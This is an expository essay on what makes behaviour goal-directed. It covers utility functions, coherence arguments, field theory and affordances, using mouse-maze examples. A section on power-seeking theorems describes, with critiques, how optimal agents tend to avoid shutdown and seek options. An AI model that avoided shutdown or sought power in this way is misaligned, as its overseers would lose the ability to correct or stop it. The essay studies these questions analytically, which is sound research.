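# How environment, the significance of events and a world model determine an agent's goals

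## What goal-directedness means and where the utility-function account falls short

Behaviour is goal-directed when it tends towards some outcome and adjusts when circumstances change. A dog that loses a scent and searches until it finds the trail again is goal-directed, while a stone rolling downhill is not, except in a stretched sense. Psychologists, economists, philosophers and AI researchers all rely on the idea, largely because knowing an agent's goal often lets them predict what it will do in situations where nobody has yet observed it.

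The usual formal account of goal-directedness comes from decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices. In this account, an agent has a fixed utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent picks whichever action has the highest expected utility. The account has a strong mathematical basis, but it seems to leave a good deal out. What an agent pursues also appears to depend on its environment, on how much an event matters to it at that moment, and on its model of how the world works. It takes some care to settle whether these factors are additions to the utility-function account or only details within it.

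### A mouse, a maze and some cheese

A mouse stands at the fork of a T-shaped maze. Cheese lies at the end of one arm, and the left arm contains a cold puddle. The mouse is the agent. Its environment is everything outside it that it can sense, act on or be affected by, including the walls, puddle, cheese and smell in the air. Its policy is the rule that links what it observes to what it does, such as "turn towards the stronger smell". Its world model is its internal representation of how things are and what would follow from its actions. The mouse's model consists of a map of the maze and a guess about the cheese.

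Reward is a signal used in learning and differs from utility, though people often confuse the two. If the mouse were simulated, a programmer might send it +1 each time after it reached the cheese, and a training procedure would use that number to change its later behaviour. A utility function ranks outcomes, and an agent that has one can consult it before acting. A mouse trained on cheese rewards need not end up with a utility function that ranks cheese highest.

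A mouse can reach the cheese without being goal-directed. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah compares two noughts-and-crosses players. One searches through the possible moves for the best one, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically under the normal rules. But if the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching player still plays perfectly, while the table player loses to almost anyone. The mouse in the maze can be tested the same way, by moving the cheese and seeing whether its route changes to match.

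MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start with a mouse and a piece of cheese. They measure how goal-directed the mouse's movements are by how well the hypothesis that it is optimising a particular utility function predicts them. They prove that, by this measure, a system cannot be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect. For example, if the mouse gets the cheese whichever way it turns, its turning left is no evidence that it was seeking cheese.

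### Computing a choice

The rule for choosing under uncertainty is short. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives it, the expected utility of an act $A$ is

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $U(o)$ is the utility of outcome $o$ and $P_A(o)$ is the probability of that outcome if the agent does $A$. The agent should choose the act with the highest total.

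Suppose cheese has a utility of 10 for the mouse and the puddle has a utility of −2, and the smell makes the mouse 70% confident that the cheese is on the left.

| | Cheese on the left (0.7) | Cheese on the right (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | cheese, wet feet: 8 | no cheese, wet feet: −2 |
| Turn right | no cheese, dry feet: 0 | cheese, dry feet: 10 |

Turning left has an expected utility of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−2) = 5, and turning right has 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the mouse should turn left despite the puddle.

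The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If wading spoiled most of the pleasure and cheese with wet feet were worth only 3, the four outcomes would keep the same ranking, but the expected utility of turning left would drop to 1.5 and the mouse should go right. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which action is best.

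A second mouse at the fork has the same goal as the first, with the same four numbers, but its map is wrong and gives the cheese only a 20% chance of being on the left. For this mouse, turning left is worth 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × (−2) = 0 and turning right is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so it turns right, into the empty arm. Since two mice with the same goal can act differently, a goal alone does not determine behaviour, and inferring goals directly from behaviour leads to mistakes. *Goal-directedness* (2022), an essay on agents with limited knowledge and inaccurate beliefs, gives the example of a wasp that drowns in a sugar-water trap. "It wanted to end up in the trap" fits what the wasp did better than "it wanted sugar". A naive scoring of explanations would also suggest that a weak chess player who loses most games is trying to lose. The essay proposes explaining behaviour by a goal together with the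 agent's limits: how far ahead it can search, what it can observe and what it is mistaken about.

None of this is a problem for the standard account, because its formula already includes probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes it as standard thinking that an agent's beliefs and desires together completely determine its choices. The more serious problem is that the other half of the formula, the utility function, rules out very little.

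### The robot that only twitches

People expect capable agents to have utility functions mainly because of a family of results called coherence arguments. Suppose a mouse prefers brie to cheddar, gouda to brie, and cheddar to gouda. It will give up a crumb to swap cheddar for brie, another to swap brie for gouda, and a third to get its cheddar back, so it ends up with the cheese it started with and has lost three crumbs. Philosophers call this a money pump. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a related theorem: an agent can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function exactly when its preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms. The agent can compare any two options, its preferences do not run in circles, no outcome is so bad that it would refuse even the smallest risk of it, and it ignores whatever two gambles have in common when choosing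 between them. It is easy to infer from these results that any sufficiently capable AI will maximise expected utility, and will therefore pursue some goal relentlessly.

Shah attacks the "therefore". In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) he takes an arbitrary policy and writes down a utility function for it:

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy would take action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

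Here $h$ is everything that has happened so far. Following the policy earns 1 at every step and departing from it earns less, so the policy maximises this function. The construction works for any policy, including those of a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter A. Both maximise expected utility, and nobody can pump either of them for money, since there is nothing they would pay to get.

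If whole histories count as outcomes, "it maximises some utility function" is true of everything, so it doesn't show that a system has a goal. Shah grants that the theorem constrains behaviour more when outcomes are snapshots of the world at a time, but he sees no reason to assume that an AI's utility function must be over snapshots. People care about histories too, so someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not been exploited by a money pump.

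One reply is to restrict which utility functions count. Shah himself writes that if a system contains an explicitly represented utility function, the function must be fairly simple, and that simple functions probably do lead to goal-directed behaviour. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* (2021) collects several proposals that go further. One is to admit a utility function only where it is the simplest good explanation of the behaviour. The mouse's function, "cheese is good, puddles are slightly bad", is short and also applies to mazes the mouse has never seen. The twitching robot's function has to list every twitch, so it is no shorter than a description of the robot's mechanism and predicts nothing more. Another proposal is to admit only functions whose expected value the agent can systematically change through its available actions. The AI researcher Richard Ngo would drop functions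 over world states and define goals in terms of the agent's own concepts.

Some restriction of this kind must be right, because people distinguish the mouse from the robot. But the theorem does not supply the restriction, so the account has to rely partly on something outside it. According to the review, Ngo argues that coherence results apply to real agents only once someone has narrowed the preferences to those that humans find relevant, and that it would be more honest to talk about goals directly.

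Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, accepts the construction in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) but denies that it settles much. She argues that even if a maximiser could behave in any way, this doesn't tell us which behaviours are likely. Coherence also concerns the fit between an agent's behaviour and the preferences and beliefs it actually has. An observer can always invent preferences that the twitching would satisfy, but if the agent's actual preferences are different and it is able to notice the mismatch, it still has reason to change.

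Grace's example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 plan with morning classes, then saves a dollar by limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. These choices are optimal under some utility function over sequences of purchases. But if the program is actually driven by preferences for having a membership, for a better membership and for keeping money, and weights them differently in each comparison, then the program, its makers and its competitors all have a reason to see the waste removed. She guesses that such repairs usually leave an agent wanting roughly what it wanted before, but with less internal conflict, so that it pursues those goals more effectively. For example, an agent that values a red ball at somewhere between ten and fifteen blue ones will more likely settle on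 twelve than come to value one exact sequence of swaps.

She notes that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and that humans have stayed incoherent under it for a very long time. She adds that the argument may not apply to systems that have nothing like preferences.

Later work also suggests that the mathematics supports the utility-function account less than it seemed to. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and a later one by the statistician Leonard Savage, do not mention exploitation or dominated strategies, meaning strategies that some alternative beats in at least one situation and matches in all the others. Money-pump arguments do mention them, but need extra assumptions that may be false. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026) shows that under Savage's axioms an act can have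 the same expected utility as another that dominates it. *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) explains that this can happen because Savage's kind of probability allows an event of positive probability to split into infinitely many pieces of probability zero. Suppose a new act improves the outcome on every piece, by amounts that shrink towards zero. For any threshold above zero, only finitely many pieces gain more than that, and together those pieces have probability zero. The total expected gain is therefore zero, although the new act is better everywhere in the event.

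No real mouse or program will meet that infinite case, and it doesn't refute Grace's simpler point that an agent working against itself wastes resources, which somebody will usually want to fix. But then the pressure to fix it comes from waste, the agent's makers and competition. That pressure depends on the agent's environment, so we have to examine the environment and can't infer the pressure from a theorem about preferences.

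### What "not a fixed utility function" might mean

The claim that an agent does not maximise a fixed utility function can mean any of three different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The mildest is that the function is fixed but applies only through the agent's model, as with the mouse that has the wrong map. *Goal-directedness* gives another example, an animal that cannot tell poisonous berries from sweet ones. Suppose a poisonous berry is worth −100 and a sweet one +2. Once more than about one plant in fifty is poisonous, the average berry has negative value and the animal should avoid them all, including the sweet ones that an onlooker can see are good for it. Its values have not changed, but they attach to "berry" because its model has no finer category. The same goal can therefore pick out different things in the world for different agents, which is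 consistent with decision theory.

A bolder claim is that how much an event matters to an agent, and whether it is good or bad, depends on the agent's inner state or on the context. Suppose the first mouse is fed until cheese is worth 1 to it instead of 10, and nothing else changes. It still has a good map and thinks the cheese is probably on the left. But turning left is now worth 0.7 × 1 − 2 = −1.3 and turning right 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so it turns right. The switch comes when the value of cheese falls below 5. To an onlooker, the full mouse and the misinformed mouse behave identically. Representing this formally requires a context-dependent utility function $U(s,c)$, whose value for a state $s$ varies with the context $c$.

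The denial may instead mean that the agent has no separate part that evaluates. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, normally uses one component to describe an agent's situation and another to score it. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) proposes instead that description and scoring emerge together from the agent's goal, so that what the mouse distinguishes in the maze and what it wants there are not independent. Shah also remarks that many humans are goal-directed even though the brain has no built-in goal from which they choose their actions. *Goal directedness*, a page on the forum LessWrong, calls agents "implicit" if they represent no goal internally yet steer their surroundings to the same end state. A mouse that simply moves toward where a smell is stronger would be an example.

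This last claim is independent of the claim about varying significance, though the two are easy to confuse. A mouse that follows a smell to its source may behave exactly as if cheese were always worth 10, so a fixed function describes it perfectly even though no part of the mouse computes one. Another mouse might have a distinct evaluating part whose output changes with every meal. Behaviour provides evidence about whether significance varies, but finding out whether there is a separate evaluator requires looking inside the mouse.

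### Writing the context into the outcome

Decision theorists have a standard answer to the claim that significance varies, which is that the outcomes were described too coarsely. Savage's theory requires that the value of an outcome not depend on the state of the world in which it occurs. If lemonade is better on hot days, the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather" rather than just "I drink lemonade". On this view, the mouse's preferences never changed, because it always valued cheese-while-hungry at 10 and cheese-while-full at 1. The function $U(s,c)$ is fixed again once we treat each pair of state and context as a single, more detailed outcome.

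In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices like the following, in which one ticket is drawn at random from a hundred.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer lottery 2 to lottery 1, and lottery 3 to lottery 4. No utility function over sums of money allows both preferences. The last column is the same within each pair, so it cancels out. The first preference then requires 34 chances of $2,400 to be worth more than 33 chances of $2,500 plus one of nothing, and the second requires them to be worth less. The philosopher John Broome suggests describing the outcomes more fully. Getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is worse than merely getting nothing. If it is treated as a separate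 outcome with a lower utility, the two preferences no longer contradict each other.

Anyone can make any pattern of choice fit expected utility theory by describing the outcomes in more detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry concedes that the theory then becomes "effectively vacuous" as a standard that an agent could fail to meet. Shah's construction takes this method to its limit by treating each entire history as an outcome, so that even the twitching robot counts as maximizing expected utility.

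Prediction suffers well before that point. Suppose the value of the mouse's four outcomes may depend on five yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is hungry, thirsty, cold, frightened or nursing young. The fixed function then needs 4 × 32 = 128 numbers instead of four, and however long we watch a mouse that is hungry and otherwise comfortable, we learn only four of them. A rule for how hunger changes the value of food would restore the predictions, but they would then come from that rule, which is about significance.

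Including the weather in the outcome also creates a problem for Savage's own theory, which requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. These assignments would include impossible acts, such as one that yields lemonade-in-hot-weather on a cold day.

Some defenders limit what an outcome can include, either by trading fit against simplicity or by holding that it is unreasonable to care about certain differences. Others accept that the theory rules nothing out, and keep it to organise a description of someone's beliefs and desires. This second position is coherent, but it gives up the claim that made utility functions interesting as a theory of goals.

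The rewritten function can also imply different behavior from the original description when the agent can choose its own context. Suppose one fixed function assigns 10 to cheese-while-hungry and 1 to cheese-while-full. The mouse should then skip breakfast when it can, so that dinner is worth more. Its choices at the fork don't support that conclusion. They show only how it ranks things when hungry and how it ranks them when full, and the numbers for each condition could be rescaled separately without changing any of its turns.

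Ulysses faces such a choice. Before sailing past the sirens, he would most like to hear them while unbound and still get home. His second choice is to get home tied to the mast, and his last is to stay on the island forever. But he foresees that once he hears the song unbound, he will prefer staying to going home. A single fixed ranking would therefore have to be circular, with staying above getting home free, getting home free above getting home tied, and getting home tied above staying. The only detail left to add to the outcomes to break the circle is the moment at which Ulysses judges them, and that is hardly a feature of the island.

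## How an environment directs behaviour

An environment can also affect an agent in plainer ways, by giving it a direction and by determining what it can do next. The island's song gives Ulysses something to steer towards, while the rope round the mast stops him from steering.

### A small thing inside a large one

Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, explain goal-directed behaviour by influences like the song. Their account, called field theory, starts from two features that the philosopher Ernest Nagel and others found in things that seem to pursue a goal. Persistence is returning to a course after a disturbance, and plasticity is reaching the same end from different starting points. A thrown ball has no persistence, because a gust that pushes it aside changes where it lands. A bacterium swimming towards food has both, because it recovers although the water constantly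 knocks it off course, and it can reach the food from any side.

Babcock and McShea argue that a goal-directed thing sits inside a larger physical structure, which they call a field. The field extends over the whole region in which the thing might wander, so it can redirect the thing from wherever it ends up. Mechanisms inside the thing detect the field and move the thing in the direction the field sets.

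A young sunflower turns from east to west over the day. The plant has mechanisms that detect light and make one side of the stem grow faster than the other, and genes that regulate them, but the information about where the sun is comes from the light. The plant shows persistence when a passing animal bends the stem the wrong way and it grows back into line, because the light still comes from the same direction. It shows plasticity in that it can also find the sun if it faces north at dawn. Sunflowers also have a daily clock, but the clock alone does not explain the turning, because they stop moving from east to west in a greenhouse with a fixed light source.

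A homing torpedo works the same way inside the sound that spreads from its target ship. If a current drags it sideways, it is still within the sound, so its steering turns it back towards the ship. It can also find the ship from any release point within the sound. Beyond the sound's range it loses both abilities, although its motor and electronics have not changed.

Here, "field" includes magnetic fields, chemical gradients and the wall of a balloon, which turns back the gas molecules inside it. The food, climate, predators and parasites around a species make up an ecological field. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, require only that a field be physical, contain the entity without the entity being one of its working parts, and be able to act on the entity. The general idea dates back at least to 1954, when the philosopher James Feibleman wrote that an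 organisation gets its mechanism from its lower levels and its purpose from its higher ones (quoted in a seminar announcement by CLEA, a research centre in Brussels).

The best evidence for the theory comes from experiments that remove the field but leave the mechanisms alone. A dung beetle rolls its ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line, before other beetles can steal it. Researchers fitted some beetles with head shields that hid the night sky. These beetles lost their way, while beetles that could see the Milky Way kept to straight paths. As Babcock and McShea point out, studying only the beetle's brain and legs would never have explained this difference.

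The Milky Way gives the beetle a fixed bearing, but the beetle could use the same stars to roll its ball straight back to the dung pile. The sky therefore explains how the beetle holds a course, but something else must explain why that course leads away from the pile.

### Genes and intentions

Babcock and McShea deny that genes guide an embryo's growth, although genes seem the obvious candidate for something inside a living thing that directs it towards an end. An egg reliably becomes an adult of the right kind, and they accept that genes largely determine whether that is a monkey or a bat. But a gene lies inside a single cell and carries no information about where in the body that cell is. Whether the cell is near the head or the tail is signalled by chemical gradients that stretch across many cells, which biologists call morphogenetic fields. Genes produce the substances that form these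 gradients, and the gradients then direct the cells.

Otherwise, each cell would need a complete list of moves in advance, timed and placed with microscopic precision, and a single mistake would ruin the embryo. Babcock and McShea compare this to a self-driving car with no map or GPS, whose every turn is fixed before it sets off.

Experiments by the biologist Michael Levin support them. If an experimenter cuts the head and tail off a flatworm and alters the electrical state of the remaining piece, the worm can regrow with a head at each end. If the worm is cut again, it regrows two heads, even though its genes have not changed. So something larger than the genome holds at least part of the body plan.

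That larger thing is still inside the worm, which seems odd for a theory of external direction. McShea and Babcock (2024) reply in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* that "external" only makes sense relative to a level. The gradient is outside the cell it guides but inside the animal. This is fair, but it makes the theory less about environments than it first appears. The 2021 paper adds that natural selection shaped the gradients, so the ultimate guidance comes from the ecology in which the species evolved. That answers a different question, because ecology explains why the worm has such a gradient but does not correct a cell when it strays.

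Babcock and McShea also consider an organism that swims towards light when young and away from it later, after a gene switches state. They argue that the light guides the organism throughout, even though the gene might seem to direct the swimming. They treat the switch as a second goal-directed system, which some gradient within the body probably guides. But because the organism responds to the same light in opposite ways at different ages, an onlooker could not tell from the light alone which goal it is pursuing.

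Intentions are even harder to explain this way, because someone who goes out to buy bread appears to get the goal only from their own mind. Babcock and McShea borrow the philosopher David Hume's view that thinking never moves anyone to act without a want. They propose that the want is a field, with conscious thought and the control of movement embedded in it. The shopper thinks about the bakery, hunts for the car keys, gets annoyed at their size and takes a twenty-minute phone call, but the want persists and keeps drawing their thoughts back to bread. The want also has sources outside the shopper, such as the smell from the bakery or a two-for-one offer in the newspaper. On a larger scale, a fall in mortgage rates leads some people to intend to buy a home.

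In 2021 they put the burden of proof on anyone who locates intentions inside consciousness. Three years later they call the proposal speculative and say it lacks positive support, although nothing known about the brain contradicts it. They mean the proposal literally, so the neural activity that makes up a want would have to surround the activity that makes up thought and motor control. Unless somebody finds such an arrangement, the story of the bread supports only the uncontroversial claim that wants persist through distraction.

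### Absent food and mistaken maps

Field theory does not easily explain why a hungry mouse searches an empty cage, where there is no smell of food to lead it. Nor does it easily explain why the mouse with the wrong map turned right into the empty arm of the maze, since nothing in that arm attracted it. In both cases the direction seems to come from inside the animal.

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, argue against inner maps on engineering grounds. If a beetle had a map wired into its brain, any mismatch between the map and the ground could send it the wrong way. If it followed a stored sequence of steps, one knock could ruin the whole journey. Steering by light from the sky avoids both problems. They acknowledge that some researchers on insect navigation believe in inner maps, but the results with head shields seem to rule them out for dung beetles.

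This is weak as a general argument. Animals with mistaken maps do go the wrong way, so the fragility of maps is no evidence that animals lack them. A map that the animal can correct is also much less fragile than one fixed at birth. Babcock and McShea's own test for guidance is that its source must have access to information about the goal. The mouse's map passes that test, even when the information is out of date.

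They have a better answer to the worry that field theory turns animals into puppets. They imagine two swimmers moving away from a beach. A rip current is carrying one out, and the other is swimming away from noisy children. Field theory counts both as goal-directed, but only the second is acting as an agent, because part of that swimmer governs the movement. That part is a brain state of wanting quiet, and the centres that control the muscles are nested inside it. On this account, agency is control by fields inside the agent. They take a modest meaning of "control" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who credits it to the psychologist B. F. Skinner. One thing controls another if changes in the first reliably show up as changes in the second.

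Agency then comes in degrees, and roughly follows how many layers of such control a thing contains. A rock falling down a well has almost none, a bacterium has a little, and a beetle has more. A bacterium alternates straight runs with random tumbles, and its runs are longer when food is getting more concentrated, so on average it drifts towards the food. Without food, it keeps running and tumbling but doesn't drift in any particular direction. Babcock and McShea hold that the bacterium has more agency without food, because nothing outside is constraining it, even though it starves. They accept this result, and say that organisms do best when they give up some control to their surroundings.

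Field theory can explain why the mouse in the empty cage keeps searching, because a want inside the mouse drives the search. It cannot explain why the mouse looks first in the corner where it found food yesterday. The mouse needs a record of where the food was to do that, and a want contains no such record. Field theory therefore works best where a signal is present, and it needs a world model added to it everywhere else.

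Other critics think the theory makes too many things count as goal-directed. McShea was already writing about machines that want things in 2013, and he and Babcock later counted both a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl and a hurricane as slightly goal-directed. In *Living systems are targeted*, Garcia-Valdecasas (2025) objects that this ignores how living things differ from processes that only run down towards greater disorder, which he calls terminal. Living things use terminal processes to hold off their own decay, and in doing so they generate their own sources of guidance. It is reasonable to reply that goal-directedness comes in degrees, but then most of the difference between a ball and a beetle has to be explained by the layers inside the beetle, not by the surrounding field.

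The theory is permissive, but it is not empty in the way that a utility function over whole histories is. Babcock and McShea give the example of caribou, whose migration often depends on mosquitoes. In the Alaskan Arctic, the insects weigh about 96 million pounds in total at their summer peak and can take 300 millilitres of blood a day from one animal. Babcock and McShea treat the whole mosquito population as a field that steers the herd towards places with fewer insects. The claim can be tested, even if calling a swarm a field sounds like a stretch: if someone cleared the mosquitoes from one valley, the herd should tend to go there.

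### The ant and the beach

A field can explain where an animal is heading without explaining the route it takes. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon described an ant making its way home across a beach. It goes round a pebble, climbs a small dune, veers off to avoid a steep slope and stops to exchange information with another ant. Its path is irregular and hard to describe. Simon attributed this complexity to the beach. The ant has a rough sense of where home is and deals with obstacles as they come up. A different creature with the same rough sense might leave a similar track.

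Moving the pebbles would show whether the ant wants to follow a winding path. If the bends move with the pebbles, the ant never wanted them, though someone who had only the drawing could easily credit it with elaborate preferences about sand. In Babcock and McShea's terms, the pebbles only knock the ant off course, and whatever indicates the direction of home brings it back.

Simon thought that people, as thinkers, were also fairly simple, and that much of the apparent complexity of their behaviour reflected their surroundings. To make this plausible, he counted a person's memory as part of the environment in which they think. This is a large concession, because the claim's interest depended on the boundary between person and environment, and counting memory this way moves much of what distinguishes one person from another into the environment.

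A beach also makes some actions possible, as well as putting obstacles in the way. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), the psychologist James Gibson called what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill, the environment's affordances. They depend on the animal as well as the place. For example, the surface of a pond supports a water strider but not a mouse. Gibson thought that affordances do not change with the animal's needs. Cheese is still edible for a mouse that has just eaten, whether or not the mouse notices it.

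Because affordances are fixed in this way, an observer can list them without knowing what the animal wants. Together, they form a map of the actions the animal can take in each place and where each action leads. Such a map is sometimes enough to predict behaviour.

### Subgoals from the structure of options

The mouse now faces a new fork. The left arm ends at a single dish of food. The right arm leads to a second junction, from which the mouse can reach any one of three other dishes. Doors close behind it, so it cannot go back, and it will live on whichever dish it picks. An onlooker knows the maze but not what this mouse likes, and so treats the utilities of the four dishes as independent draws from one continuous distribution.

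Each dish is then equally likely to be the best of the four. Three of them lie to the right, so the best dish is on the right with probability 3/4. This holds whether the distribution is flat, bell-shaped or lopsided. With $k$ dishes on the right and one on the left, the probability is $k/(k+1)$.

A subgoal is something an agent pursues for the sake of something else. The layout of the maze makes reaching the second junction a subgoal for the mouse in three cases out of four. If all four dishes lay behind one doorway, going through it would be a subgoal whatever the mouse liked.

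*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a general result of this kind for Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each other state. The policy maximises the number that a reward function gives each state, so the reward function has the same role as the utility function in the maze.

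The theorem relies on counting rearrangements of rewards, so it needs no probability distribution over them. Any four different numbers, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four dishes in 24 orders, and 18 of these put the largest number on the right. When the left dish has the largest number, swapping it with the number of one fixed dish on the right makes that dish the best. Different orders remain different after this swap, so the best dish must be on the right in at least as many orders as it is on the left.

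In the general case, let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of long-run patterns, where a pattern records how much of its time the agent eventually spends in each state. Staying with one dish forever is a simple pattern. Suppose that $D$ contains a copy of $D'$, meaning that some pairwise swap of states turns every pattern in $D'$ into a pattern in $D$. Suppose also that the patterns outside both sets that could be strictly best share no states with the patterns inside them. Then for any reward function $R$, letting $R'$ run over all the rearrangements of $R$,

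$$\#\{R' : \text{only } D \text{ contains a best pattern}\} \;\geq\; \#\{R' : \text{only } D' \text{ contains a best pattern}\}$$

If $D$ also contains a pattern outside the copy that is strictly best for some reward function, the reverse inequality does not hold in general. In the maze, $D'$ is the lone dish and $D$ is the other three.

Further assumptions are that the number of states is finite, that the agent always knows which one it is in, and that its policy is optimal. The agent is also assumed to maximise its average reward over an unlimited future, so nothing that happens on the way makes any difference. This last assumption matters a lot, because a mouse that cared only about its next step would have no reason to prefer the right arm. The first stretch of either corridor is equally likely to please it.

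Turner and colleagues also define power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward that an agent starting in state $s$ can collect if each step counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. The formula averages this over possible reward functions, leaves out the reward for already being in $s$, and rescales the result. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and corridors and junctions count as states, the corridor to the lone dish has a power of 1/2 and the second junction has a power of 3/4. The 3/4 matches the earlier probability because, for evenly spread rewards, the chance that the lone dish has a lower reward than the best of the other three equals the expected reward of that best dish.

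The application that has drawn most attention is shutdown. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a state the agent cannot leave. Since this is usually one end state among many, most rearrangements of a reward function make it best to end up in a different one. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules of movement but discarding its score. Being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leads to thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to eating dots.

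### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem describes where an optimal agent ends up if getting there doesn't lower its utility. Suppose the utilities of the dishes are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the right arm now contains a puddle. If wading through it lowers the mouse's utility by 0.25, the chance that turning right is better falls from 75% to about 50%. If wading lowers it by 0.5, the chance falls to about 27%.

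Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help the agent reach its goals. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with his ends, he writes, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, by Thorstad, draws the same distinction. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that arguments for instrumental convergence also need an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts do not support the alarming conclusions.

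Gallow then considers an agent whose desires are random. He proves that in any single decision, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of two given acts. With three or more acts, though, some can be more likely than others to be the agent's favourite. An act with a certain result is more likely to be the favourite than a gamble is, because a gamble's expected utility is an average over its possible results and so tends to be middling. In one of his examples, the chances for three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He sees no reason to think that acquiring resources or technology generally leaves less to chance, so this result gives little support to the usual list of intermediate goals.

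Gallow's result for sequences of choices agrees with the maze. Each day an agent can take that day's prize and end the game, or wait for the next one. If its desires are random, it will very probably wait on the first day, because it is comparing one prize with the best of all the later ones. But a preference for having more choices is different from a preference for staying alive. He imagines an agent that can either stop safely or play Russian roulette, and gets the same offer each time it survives. More possible plans begin with pulling the trigger than with stopping, so an agent with random desires is more likely to pull it.

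Gallow also objects to how such theorems usually describe outcomes. Suppose that the left arm offers cheddar and the right arm offers a choice of cheddar or brie. If the mouse cares only about the cheese, it never has a reason to go left. But if it also cares which way it went, cheddar from the left arm and cheddar from the right arm are different outcomes. If the value it places on each outcome is drawn independently, cheddar from the left arm is the best of the three a third of the time, so the mouse will usually, but not always, prefer the right arm. Gallow thinks that real decisions are like this, and counts Turner and colleagues among those who assume that they are not.

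From the same reasoning he derives a bias towards keeping one's present desires, since an agent that changes them usually loses the option of acting on the old ones. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even this, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. The calculation for the fork also depends on the assumption that the mouse will rank the dishes at the second junction as it does now.

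The result is harder to apply to trained AI systems, because their policies are seldom optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, extends the theory to learned policies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes later theorems, including one by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár on agents that learn a goal compatible with their training and then meet a new situation. It also notes Turner's argument that trained policies do not in general optimise reward, and leaves open whether current systems represent shutdown as a disadvantage.

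The maze example depends mostly on the assumption that the onlooker knows nothing about what the agent wants. Such an onlooker can reasonably count every rearrangement equally. But Turner and colleagues grant that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some rearrangements much more likely than others. People also know a fair amount about mice. If the three dishes on the right hold sand and the one on the left holds cheese, a hungry mouse that knows the maze will go left.

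## How events come to matter to an agent

That prediction depends on the mouse being hungry, since cheese is worth much less to a full one. Psychologists have measured for decades how the significance of an event (how much it matters) changes for rats. Their results rule out some simple accounts of how an animal values things.

### Spoiling the reward

A rat may press a lever in order to get food, or only because earlier rewards have linked the sight of the lever to the movement. Psychologists call the second kind of pressing a habit. The two kinds look alike, and both continue despite small disturbances, since a rat can reach the lever from any corner of the cage.

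To tell them apart, psychologists use a narrower definition of goal-directed action. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* defines such an action as one that combines knowledge of what the action causes with the current value of that outcome. To test for this, researchers make the food less valuable to the rat while it is away from the lever, then see whether it presses less.

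In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind whether they pressed or not. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session. Adams and Dickinson then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. According to a later article by Dickinson and two colleagues, they created the aversions with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. When the rats returned to the lever, which now produced nothing, those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the controls.

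The lever had to produce nothing in this test, because a rat that got a disgusting pellet for pressing could learn to stop without already knowing what the lever produced. The controls had also been ill, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats had never experienced pressing followed by something nasty, so they must have combined two separate pieces of knowledge, that the lever produces this food and that this food is now bad.

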